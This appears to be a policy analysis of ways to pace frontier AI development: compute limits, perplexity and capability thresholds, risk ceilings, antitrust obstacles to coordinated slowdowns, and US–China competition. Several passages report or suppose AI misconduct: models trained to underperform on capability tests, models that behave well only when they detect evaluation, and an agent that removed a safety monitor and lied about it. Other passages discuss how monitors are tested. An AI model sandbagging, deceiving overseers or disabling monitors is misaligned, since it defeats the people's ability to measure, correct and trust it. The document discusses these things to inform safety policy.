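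A percentage limit also loosens as companies buy more chips. If compute doubles every six months, a 20% share after ten months is about as much compute as the 66% share was at the start. The AI Futures Project would have the government measure the models' capabilities and adjust the percentages. Companies might then train their models to do badly on the tests. The project expects auditors to catch most of this by training the models further on the tested skills, which should reveal any hidden ability.

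### Whether a government could impose these limits

The AI Futures Project says the US government could already, with little preparation, require companies to slow down. Another reader of its blog disagrees. He argues that no federal statute mentions the allocation of compute, and that the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry, is meant to increase production, so a court might not accept its use to reduce computing in data centres. He estimates that a new law and its regulations would take four to six years. Other readers replied that Congress has passed emergency bills within days. That is true, but the auditors and accounting methods would still need preparation.

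### Compute limits or capability thresholds

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute, Diario TI reports. The weaknesses of compute limits give his view considerable support. A cap can stop a harmless run and permit a dangerous one that uses better algorithms, and it doesn't reward a company for making its models safer. The AI Futures Project concedes that fixed-percentage limits add most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak. Time is more valuable later, when mistakes are more dangerous and the models can help with safety research. A company that catches its model trying to corrupt the next one should also withdraw that model, but a limit on research compute does not require this.

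Compute, however, is much harder to dispute than assessed risk. An official who wants to punish a company can exaggerate the danger of its models, and an influential company can get a lenient assessment, but a count of GPU-hours leaves less room for either. The project gives this as an argument for compute limits, although it would ultimately prefer a ceiling on assessed risk.

The two approaches can also work together. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes setting thresholds for the automated research most likely to cause severe harm. Once a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff to safety or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they want to avoid slowing the use of existing models and are still unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh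 its drawbacks. Their design would not restrict companies until there was evidence of danger. It would therefore depend on someone detecting the danger in time, whereas a waiting period applies even if no one has noticed it.

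## Capability thresholds and risk ceilings

Waiting periods and compute limits hold back harmless models along with dangerous ones. A threshold rule instead lets a company continue once it has shown that the next step is safe enough. The company measures a model's abilities during development and stops if they reach a stated level. It then presents evidence that its safeguards work at that level, and an outside body decides whether it may continue to the next threshold.

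Suppose the threshold is the ability to break into a corporate network without human help. A developer whose model reached it might have to show that thieves could not steal the weights and that its monitoring would catch the model attacking anyone. Work could resume the same week if reviewers were convinced, but would otherwise stay paused until the developer had improved its safeguards. Developers would therefore have a commercial reason to get better at safety work, because it would reduce the time they lost.

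The evidence usually takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that developers should not train AI systems without a strong case that the systems would remain under human control, The Tribune reports. In November, OpenAI published two proposals for industry-wide thresholds.

### Measuring a model by its predictions

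The first came on 22 November from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that developers should agree on limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, because he believes that new abilities mostly come from better prediction.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually came next, so a confident, correct prediction has a loss close to 0. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss:

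perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

An average loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of 7.39, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.39 equally likely tokens. A loss of 1.9 gives 6.69. Each 0.1 reduction in loss lowers perplexity by about 9.5%.

OpenAI publishes the loss itself, which it calls log-perplexity. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. After the company moved to a model that scored about 0.76, it began getting answers to open mathematics problems it had been giving its models for more than a year. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He doesn't know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also thinks that AI could produce many basic advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon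 as 2027, and that monitoring is unlikely to improve as quickly.

Unlike a compute cap, a limit on perplexity would account for progress from better algorithms. Developers also track the loss throughout a training run, so a company could stop at the limit instead of discovering later that it had crossed it.

But perplexity measures only pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in written steps, can make the model much more capable without changing its score. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from reasoning and from training after pretraining, so a limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of it.

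Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and therefore wants "other measurements" as well. He also concedes, in a passage quoted in Mint's *Explained*, that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could achieve. No text is perfectly predictable, so loss can't fall to zero, and as models approach the minimum, smaller reductions in loss will correspond to larger gains in ability. A regulator therefore can't assume that evenly spaced thresholds are separated by equally safe steps.

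### Comparing scores from different companies

Developers use different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose two companies test their models on the same 1,000 bytes of text (a byte holds roughly one English letter). The first company's tokeniser produces 250 tokens, and its model has an average loss of 2.0 per token. The second company's produces 200 tokens, and its model has an average loss of 2.5. Both models have a total loss of 500, so they predict the passage equally well. But their perplexities, which are calculated from the average loss per token, are 7.39 and 12.18.

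Dividing by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens removes the difference:

bits per byte = (average loss × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts the result into bits. Both models then score 0.72.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggests using bits per byte for future comparisons. Microsoft didn't need the conversion for its own model, MAI-2 Base, because it uses OpenAI's tokeniser and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. The model scored 0.819, which Suleyman puts in the same range as the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

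Bits per byte scores from different test texts aren't comparable, since some texts are much easier to predict than others, and the metric still doesn't measure reasoning. OpenAI tests its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of their training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Outsiders cannot verify the scores, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). If companies all used the same public text, it could leak into their training data and raise their scores without improving their models. A government agency could avoid both problems by keeping a secret test set and running it on every company's models.

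Ajeya Cotra of METR calls perplexity a natural metric for limits. thezvi thinks that, for now, each company need only publish the perplexity trend across its own models. That would help outsiders see whether progress was speeding up. But a shared limit needs scores that are comparable across companies, or a company could meet it by changing its tokeniser.

### Limits relative to people

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed two principles for shared standards: developers should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and they should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first principle would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, because OpenAI believes people could lose control of something far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people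 become more capable.

Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other evaluations. It suits the second principle better than the first, because successive thresholds need only a scale on which more capable models score better, while a limit relative to people requires comparing models with people. Nobody's job is to predict the next token in a codebase, so a score of 0.70 does little to show whether a model is better than a human researcher. That comparison would have to come from tests of research, persuasion or strategy.

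The first threshold would depend on monitorability, meaning whether people can tell what a model is doing and why. Developers now rely heavily on reading the model's chain of thought. According to Business Today, Brockman warns that this may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it out. Pachocki gives a successor to this kind of monitoring as an example of a milestone that would justify passing a limit.

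To test a new monitor, testers might have a model attempt 300 acts of sabotage. If the monitor catches every one, they can be fairly confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such attempts, because a monitor that missed 1% would have only a 5% chance of a perfect result (0.99^300). But the result applies only to the kind of sabotage they tried, and a more capable model might invent another kind.

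Neither proposal contains a number. Pachocki did not specify the first limit or when it should start, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman also do not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman calls the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. A proposal this general is a reasonable way to begin a discussion, but any company could endorse it today without changing its plans.

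### A ceiling on assessed risk

The AI Futures Project would limit risk directly and treats capability and compute as only rough guides to it. In its ideal regime, outside assessors would study each company's safety case and estimate the risk the company was creating. The government would cap that estimate, and the project gives the example of 1% existential risk per company per month.

A risk ceiling would reward safety in ways that other limits don't. A company could switch to an algorithm that was ten times less efficient but safer, and the lower risk estimate might let it continue when it would otherwise have to stop. Companies could also advance quickly while the danger was low, then spend longer with models capable enough to help with safety research.

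The project judges that this regime could reduce the risk in Gan's takeoff scenario from 75% to about 40%. Even if that is right, the remaining risk is terrible, and the regime's appeal depends on how bad the alternatives are.

A monthly cap can also permit more danger than it seems to. If three companies each ran a 1% risk a month for 18 months, the cumulative hazard would be 0.54 and the probability of catastrophe would be 42%. A cap on cumulative hazard over the whole period would limit that probability directly.

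### When a risk limit meets a deadline

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* compares six rules, including several from the previous section:

| Rule | What the company must do | What a regulator must check |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research | How the company classifies its compute |
| Pause, with compute going to customers | Stop using compute for any research | That no compute improves models |
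| Pause, with compute going to safety | Move compute from capability research to safety research | That capability research has stopped and the safety work is real |
| Lag on research models | Use only older models for capability research | Which models researchers use |
| Safety floor | Move compute from customers to safety research | How the company classifies its compute |
| Risk ceiling | Slow down enough to stay below the limit and move the spare compute to safety research | The risk itself |

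The first five rules fix how a company uses its compute or its models. The regulator knows in advance how much delay they will cause, but the remaining risk depends on how productive safety research is. A risk ceiling fixes the risk instead, so the delay depends on that productivity. In Gan's main scenario, the ceiling delays development by 12 months. The delay rises to 25 months if safety research is half as productive, and to 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

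Delays that long could let a foreign rival catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would take about a year if the leading country stopped, so Gan sets a deadline that requires every stage of development to arrive no more than 12 months late. He then asks when a regulator can promise to meet both the deadline and the risk ceiling.

Gan's ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. Without any safety research, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, which would make a catastrophe within a month about 94% likely. Researchers would have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to bring it down to the ceiling. Each halving takes 2.9 months if all compute goes to safety research and the research is as productive as Gan assumes, so the full reduction takes 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at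 full speed plus 12 of delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes (17.2/30), no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

That calculation leaves no compute for developing the model. Gan shows that a company could do enough safety research and still develop the model if safety research were at least 69% as productive as he assumes. It would spend a year entirely on safety research, then repeat its original development path with an eighth of its compute and put the rest into safety. At 69%, the probability of catastrophe would be 8%. Between 57% and 69%, he doesn't know whether any policy would work.

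The plan leaves customers with no service for 30 months. Few companies could survive that without a subsidy, so the plan is more useful as evidence that a solution exists than as a model for a law. It also requires early safety research to remain useful. If half of the knowledge from that research stops applying as models improve, the plan fails even at the productivity Gan assumes.

The minimum productivity of safety research also depends on the starting estimate of risk. By the same arithmetic, if the risk at full speed were 25% instead of 75% and the ceiling stayed the same, the minimum would fall from 57% of Gan's figure to about 35%. But nobody has measured this productivity, so a government that writes both limits into law should decide beforehand which one it would relax.

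Gan also compares the rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. Compute floors lower the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, and a pause that moves compute to safety research lowers it by 21 to 68. The ceiling's effect varies more, from lowering the probability by 74 points to raising it by 24. The ceiling can raise the risk because it doesn't slow development until the risk is already high, at about month 13 of 18 in the main scenario. If safety research achieves little after that, the company just spends longer with dangerous models. The ceiling does better when more capable models make safety research more productive, as the AI Futures Project hopes they will.

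### Who sets the number

In a 2026 essay, OpenAI says that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. It took a similar position in 2023 in *Governance of superintelligence*, in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever discussed limiting yearly growth in capability and creating an international inspectorate. They wrote that people around the world should decide the limits on AI democratically, but admitted that OpenAI didn't yet know how to design a process for this. The 2026 essay doesn't solve this problem either.

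If companies wrote the standards together, they could end up deciding how much risk to accept, which is a political question, as well as how much risk a model creates, which is a technical one. A developer would naturally favour a limit that its next model would not reach. There is also no scientific way to choose between a limit of 0.70 and one of 0.65, since nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which scores, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has pointed out.

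Pachocki proposes starting with one limit and developing a framework for later ones. If the first limit proved too strict, it would cause some delay but regulators could revise it, whereas a limit that was too loose might fail before anyone could correct it. This favours a cautious first limit but also makes agreement harder. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no report of another developer accepting the plan when OpenAI announced it. Microsoft has since backed publishing the scores, a much smaller commitment than accepting a limit. Anthropic prefers tests of specific capabilities but, according to thezvi, has not named a concrete alternative.

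### Models that recognise a test

A threshold rule fails if a model behaves well only when it detects a test. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when developers are evaluating or training them, and current alignment checks to become less reliable. According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI disclosed in October that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and then lied about it.

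Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to test such models and to have experts try to break each safety case before anyone uses the model. Embedded evaluators could also compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary work, when it has less reason to expect a test. Perplexity is probably harder for a model to manipulate than an exam, because developers can measure it before they train the model to pursue goals. But perplexity measures only capability, so developers would still need other evidence that their safeguards work.

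A safety case can also assume that the model is untrustworthy and rely on containing it. This approach doesn't require trusting the model's behaviour in tests, but it needs much better containment than OpenAI had before the Hugging Face break-in.

### Whether a risk estimate can support a legal decision

A company that loses permission to train a model worth billions will probably challenge the decision in court. It could find respected experts who put the risk far below the assessor's estimate, and the judge would have little evidence for choosing between the estimates. A year without a catastrophe would add little, because a company at a legal limit of 1% risk per month has an 89% chance of getting through the year without one, and a company at three times that limit still has a 70% chance.

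Aviation regulators also use numerical estimates of risk, but they have decades of records on how parts fail. Nobody has comparable records for a loss of control over AI. The AI Futures Project, which accepts that estimates for AI are subjective, would start with simpler limits and introduce the risk ceiling once assessors were better prepared.

A law could make these decisions easier to defend by requiring proof of narrower claims. A court can examine whether a monitor caught 300 planted attacks, or whether an assessor followed the required procedure. The law could also put the burden of proof on the developer, so that doubt would count against permission. OpenAI's second principle is consistent with this, since developers would have to demonstrate that their safeguards were adequate. The main advantage of estimating total risk is that it can account for dangers nobody had thought to list,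 which narrower claims would still omit.

### Pressure to approve

By the time a finished model reaches the reviewers, its developer may have spent billions on it and promised it to customers. The company will press for approval, and politicians may join in if a foreign rival is close. Westover and Sheffield's warning about a "stamp of approval" is most serious when reviewers assess a finished model.

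Proponents have two replies. OpenAI argues that common standards would stop careful companies from falling behind, so companies would have less to fear from a delay. The AI Futures Project points out that under a ceiling, a company that wants to move faster has to reduce risk. Both replies assume that reviewers can recognise real safety improvements. If they can't, the easiest way to get permission is to write a more persuasive safety case.

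Reviewing the case before training, as Altman suggested at the United Nations, would reduce this pressure because the company would have less money at stake. But the reviewers would have to judge the risk of a model that did not yet exist.

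## Agreements between companies and antitrust law

Somebody has to write and enforce thresholds, ceilings and compute limits. If the leading companies did this themselves, they would not have to wait for a legislature. In the two-company game, an agreement to be careful would raise each company's payoff from 10 to 46. But such an agreement might be illegal in the United States, where a court could order the companies to abandon it and pay damages to their customers.

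Courts and regulators have good reason to be suspicious of agreements to pause development. Suppose two companies would each spend money on a better model only to keep up with each other. If they agree not to build these models, both save the money, neither loses market share, and customers go without the improvement. From the outside, this agreement looks like a pause for safety, and the companies would have an incentive to describe it as one.

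### How a US court would treat a slowdown

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between businesses that unreasonably restrain trade. It doesn't apply to a company that slows down by itself. Rivals that slow down at the same time don't necessarily break it either, since they may all be reacting to the same event. But an agreement can be illegal without being written down, and a court can infer one from meetings and public statements.

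Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as an output restriction, which is an agreement among competitors to limit the quantity, quality or pace of production. Courts treat the plainest output restrictions as illegal per se, meaning that they don't consider any justification. In 1990 the Supreme Court applied this rule to lawyers in Washington who had refused new court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees, despite their argument that better pay would mean better defence for poor clients.

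Courts judge other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They usually reserve per se treatment for familiar kinds of restraint. No court has ruled on whether an AI slowdown is one of them, so the companies would have a credible argument for the more lenient rule of reason.

Laboratories that agree to slow down could still lose under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court held that the rule of reason does not allow the defense that competition itself is harmful. A laboratory that defends a slowdown by saying that racing is dangerous would make a very similar claim.

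David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, has a more promising defence. According to the French technology site Clubic, he argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AI services will be worth 2,000 to customers in total, and a slowdown lowers the chance of losing all of that value from 10% to 5%. The slowdown saves customers 100 on average, so if it costs them 50, they are still 50 better off. This argument presents safety as higher output, which antitrust law recognises as a benefit. But a judge would have to accept an estimate of how much the slowdown reduces the risk, and nobody can measure that.

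Lawrence also relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, under which competitors may accept a restriction that is reasonably necessary for a legitimate joint project. If three laboratories built a shared test for dangerous cyber abilities and agreed not to release a model while the test was running, a court might allow the delay because it serves the test. An agreement simply to release models six months later is not part of any such project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies hurt themselves by calling for a slowdown, when they could have proposed joint safety protocols that happened to slow releases.

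The wording would help only if it were true. If the protocol took a week and the companies waited six months, the restriction would go far beyond what the project needed.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some further protection. Courts must judge a qualifying research venture under the rule of reason, and companies that promptly notify the government of the venture face single damages instead of the usual triple damages. These protections would suit a joint laboratory for alignment research. But the Act generally excludes agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, as a slowdown agreement would.

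### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett anticipated the problem in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), an early design for a slowdown triggered by dangerous capabilities. Developers would test their models for such capabilities. If a developer found one, it would pause some of its research and notify the other developers, who would pause related work too. The developers would then study the capability, add safeguards, and resume work once they met agreed safety thresholds.

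Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, and the legal risk differs a good deal between them:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under pressure from the public. This involves no agreement, but a developer that ignores the pressure gains on the others.
- Developers agree in advance to pause together. This deals with the competitive problem most directly and carries the most obvious antitrust risk.
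- Developers hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails. The auditor may make the test more credible, but competitors can break antitrust law by coordinating through a third party.
- A law requires developers to run the tests and pause.

Alaga and Schuett thought the scheme promising but named antitrust law as a particular obstacle. The scheme would be easier to defend than a general promise to go slower. A specific finding triggers the pause and a safety threshold ends it, which would help the companies argue that they had restricted competition no more than necessary. However, a court that applied the per se rule would not consider that argument.

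### The carmakers' agreement on emissions

Agreements about technology can also break European antitrust law, even if they don't fix prices. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding on systems that inject a fluid called AdBlue into diesel exhaust to remove harmful nitrogen oxides. Daimler also took part but avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. The three companies had met for years to discuss the technology. They agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills, and assured one another that none would clean exhaust more thoroughly than the law required.

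The carmakers had the technology to do better, and the Commission held that they had illegally agreed not to compete in using it. It considered some of their cooperation lawful, such as standardising the filler neck for the fluid.

The case doesn't show that an AI slowdown would be illegal in Europe, because the carmakers held back a feature that protected the public, whereas the laboratories would hold back capabilities to protect the public. The closest equivalent to the carmakers' conduct would be an agreement among laboratories to do no more safety work than a common standard required. Roger Alford, a law professor and former antitrust official, warns that a collective decision not to deploy safety measures could bring similar accusations in the United States. A common standard is therefore legally safer if it sets a minimum that every company is free to exceed.

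### The request for a waiver

After Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause in June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one. Amodei later acknowledged the difficulty in his September essay. He wrote that the government would not have to take part in talks between laboratories but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as CBS News reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

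Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), responded three days later, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He was making the capture objection, that the leading companies wanted protection from competitors. The Justice Department, which also enforces antitrust law, was more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, offered a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern. He said nobody had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

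The companies may also have asked for much more than a waiver for conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

Two antitrust enforcers from the Biden administration also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, said existing law could deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, said companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products and that antitrust law already permits legitimate collaboration on safety, according to an analysis on Mondaq.

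Kanter is probably right about most safety work, but that doesn't settle whether companies may agree on a pace of development. His claim that companies can make safe products without coordinating has the same weakness as Zuckerberg's, since a company has less reason to prevent harm that falls mainly on outsiders. Amodei's request also falls short, because permission to talk about safety would not allow companies to limit development together.

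### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. They are asking for triple damages and an injunction, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's essay was an offer, and that Altman, Musk and Hassabis accepted it by publicly agreeing with it the same day. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or minutes, and Stan quotes them describing an agreement "proposed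 in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

The plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew coordination was legally risky. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs say these statements show that the companies went ahead despite knowing the risk.

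This is weaker than it sounds. Altman's full statement, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, was about giving the public confidence in safety, which a company can do alone. Lehane described work on AI risks, which need not include any promise about the speed of development. Agreeing with an essay also differs from agreeing to do what it proposes. The plaintiffs would have a much stronger case if they found messages in which the companies discussed training schedules or release dates.

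The plaintiffs would also have difficulty showing harm to consumers. They say that subscriptions are worth less if models improve more slowly than they would have under competition. But they sued within a week of the alleged agreement, and Anthropic released a new model four days later. Even if progress did slow, the plaintiffs would have to separate the effect of an agreement from that of the pauses companies adopted for their own reasons after the Hugging Face incident.

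If ten million subscribers each received $1 a month less in value for six months, the loss would be $60 million and triple damages would be $180 million. These figures depend on the assumed $1, and nobody knows how good the models would have been without the slowdown. A plaintiff seeking an injunction needs to show only a threatened loss, so an injunction may be easier to win than damages. It would also do more to stop a slowdown, since the companies could easily afford the damages.

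The plaintiffs object to collective restraint, which they call a "shortcut", but not to a company slowing down alone for safety. If they win, each company will still be free to be careful on its own, but it will have to bear all the resulting losses itself.

The case was still at an early stage in November 2026. SpaceXAI had tried to separate itself from the other defendants and take its part of the dispute to arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed this (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). A judge refused to let it separate (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling did not decide whether the companies had made an illegal agreement.

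### Four ways to make coordination lawful

| Route | Who provides it | Effect on private lawsuits | Could it cover a limit on pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Justice Department and FTC | May persuade a court | Unlikely |
| Business review letter | Justice Department | May persuade a court | Only if the Department accepts the plan |
| Statutory exemption | Congress | Can block them | Yes, if Congress says so |
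| Government mandate | Congress, or an agency it empowers | Removes most of their basis | Yes |

In a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, the Justice Department and the FTC said companies could usually share technical information about threats, such as the signatures of an attack, without raising antitrust concerns. They contrasted this with competitive information such as prices, output and business plans. A slowdown agreement would fall into the second category. Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on safety coordination in 2023, and Woodward said the administration was considering updating the 2014 statement for AI. But guidance does not bind private plaintiffs, who could sue over an agreement even if both agencies approved it.

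A business review letter applies to a single plan. Companies describe what they intend to do, and the Justice Department tells them whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. A letter would work well for a shared test or a system for reporting incidents. The usual process can be slow, but in 2020 the Department promised answers within seven days for projects dealing with COVID-19. The companies would have to disclose their plan and keep to it, and the Department could change its mind.

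Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in agency guidance or letters. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that agencies shouldn't weigh safety against competition, and that *Professional Engineers* may forbid them to. If it does, no guidance could make a slowdown agreement legal.

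Only Congress can create a real exemption. It did so for the exchange of cyber threat information in 2015, and it could do the same for specified agreements about frontier models. The Defense Production Act already offers similar protection to companies that join a government-sponsored agreement for national defence, because they can cite that agreement as a defence in an antitrust case. But using the Act for a slowdown would require a president willing to sponsor one, and Trump opposes a slowdown. An exemption would also leave companies to decide whether to take part and how far to slow down.

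A mandate solves both problems. If the law requires every frontier developer to wait 60 days, each waits to comply with it, so there is no agreement between competitors for a court to condemn. Officials who answer to the public choose the limit, and it also covers companies that would never have volunteered. A mandate still needs careful drafting, because if it merely told the companies to agree on a limit, they would again be negotiating over how hard to compete.

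Informal government approval would not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known about their buying programmes and gone along with them. The Supreme Court ruled that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised the programmes. Congress has not authorised the White House accord either, so the president's signature would not protect the companies if the standards they write under the accord limited the pace of development.

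### What companies may do already

A company can slow down alone, publish the conditions under which it will pause, and admit embedded evaluators. Holland & Knight notes that embedded evaluators require no coordination between competitors. Companies can also warn one another about attacks, report incidents, test models jointly and share safety methods, as long as they don't use the meetings to discuss release dates or training plans. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more freedom to cooperate in these ways than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

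Fear of an investigation may still stop companies from cooperating in ways the law allows. A federal investigation can take years and require millions of pages of documents, Clubic notes, even if it finds nothing wrong. Lawyers may tell a company to avoid a legal meeting, so clear guidance would be useful even though it couldn't authorise a slowdown.

A promise to pause if a competitor does carries more antitrust risk than one that depends only on a company's own models, such as "we will pause if our models can break into a bank". If a company says "we will pause if OpenAI does" and OpenAI makes a matching promise, a plaintiff could call the first promise an offer and the second an acceptance. Companies that want a common limit take less legal risk by asking Congress for one. The Supreme Court has long protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims, even when the law that competitors ask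 for would reduce competition.

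## Slowing down at home while other countries continue

An American law could make every American company wait, so that none would fall behind another by waiting, but it would not bind a company in Beijing. No regulator has authority over AI development in both the United States and China, so a careful country can fall behind a faster one, just as a careful company can.

President Trump cites competition with China as his reason for refusing a slowdown. He says the United States leads China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Amodei also thinks a Chinese lead would be dangerous but, according to thezvi, considers the American advantage large enough to allow reasonable precautions. They therefore disagree mainly about how long the United States could slow down before China caught up.

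### How far behind China is

Estimates of the American lead over China measure different things. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says the best Chinese models trail American ones "by several months or more" on benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, programming and long practical tasks. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese models now have the abilities American models had four to eight months ago.

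The gap in computing power is much wider. Huawei, Nvidia's largest Chinese competitor, will supply an estimated 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to an analysis Anthropic cited in a May 2026 policy paper (reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*). These figures compare only the two chipmakers, so they leave out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent abroad.

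Benchmarks can understate or overstate a developer's abilities. They leave out unreleased models, of which Anthropic had three as of early November. They can also overstate a follower's abilities, because a model trained on a rival's answers may match the rival's scores even if its developer could not have made the underlying advances. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, especially when judged by whether China would go on to push the frontier much further.

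### Why catching up takes longer than the lag

A country that is six months behind would not necessarily draw level six months after the leader stopped. Gan models a follower that advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of methods and models from the leader. One channel of diffusion is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. In simplified form:

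follower's speed = own research + δ × gap

δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The closer the follower gets, the less it has left to copy.

Suppose the follower is 6 units of capability behind the leader and gains 1 unit a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion, which shrinks in proportion to the gap. If the leader halts, the follower closes the first 3 units in just under four months. By then diffusion adds only 0.4 units a month and is still falling, so the remaining 3 units take more than eight months. Catching up takes about 12 months in total, twice the original six-month lag.

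Gan's full model, in which research speeds up as models improve, also uses 12 months for a follower that starts six months behind. Both figures are inputs taken from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan calculated that they would be consistent if the follower got 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. In the simplified version, a four-month lag would imply a diffusion share of 94%, and an eight-month lag 58%. Nobody has measured the share directly.

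Most proposals would slow the leader without stopping it. If the leader in the example had also been gaining 1 unit a month and dropped to half that speed, the gap would shrink towards 2.25 units. The follower would never overtake, because the leader would still be advancing faster than the follower could through its own research alone. But if the leader later had to halt completely, the follower would catch up in about 7 months instead of 12. A single three-month halt would close about 40% of the gap, and the leader would eventually regain most of that after returning to full speed.

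These numbers support Amodei's view that the United States can slow down modestly without losing its lead, but they give less support to a severe slowdown. In Gan's full model, the leader can stay ahead indefinitely if it devotes at least 0.86% of its computing power to capability research. The rule that worked best for three competing laboratories in his other paper left only 0.06% for that research, and at that level a foreign follower would overtake them after about 13.6 months.

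### Rules that let the follower draw level

The follower can cause a catastrophe too, so a rule that makes American development safer could still make the world more dangerous. Gan tests several domestic rules against a follower that races throughout and gains safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at full speed. The table gives the probability of a catastrophe in either country:

| Leader's rule | If the first country to finish ends the danger | Part of that risk from the follower | If both programmes run to the end |
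|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, computing power to safety research | 29% | 10% | 94% |
| Compute floors (5% for capability research, 25% for safety) | 41% | 31% | 86% |
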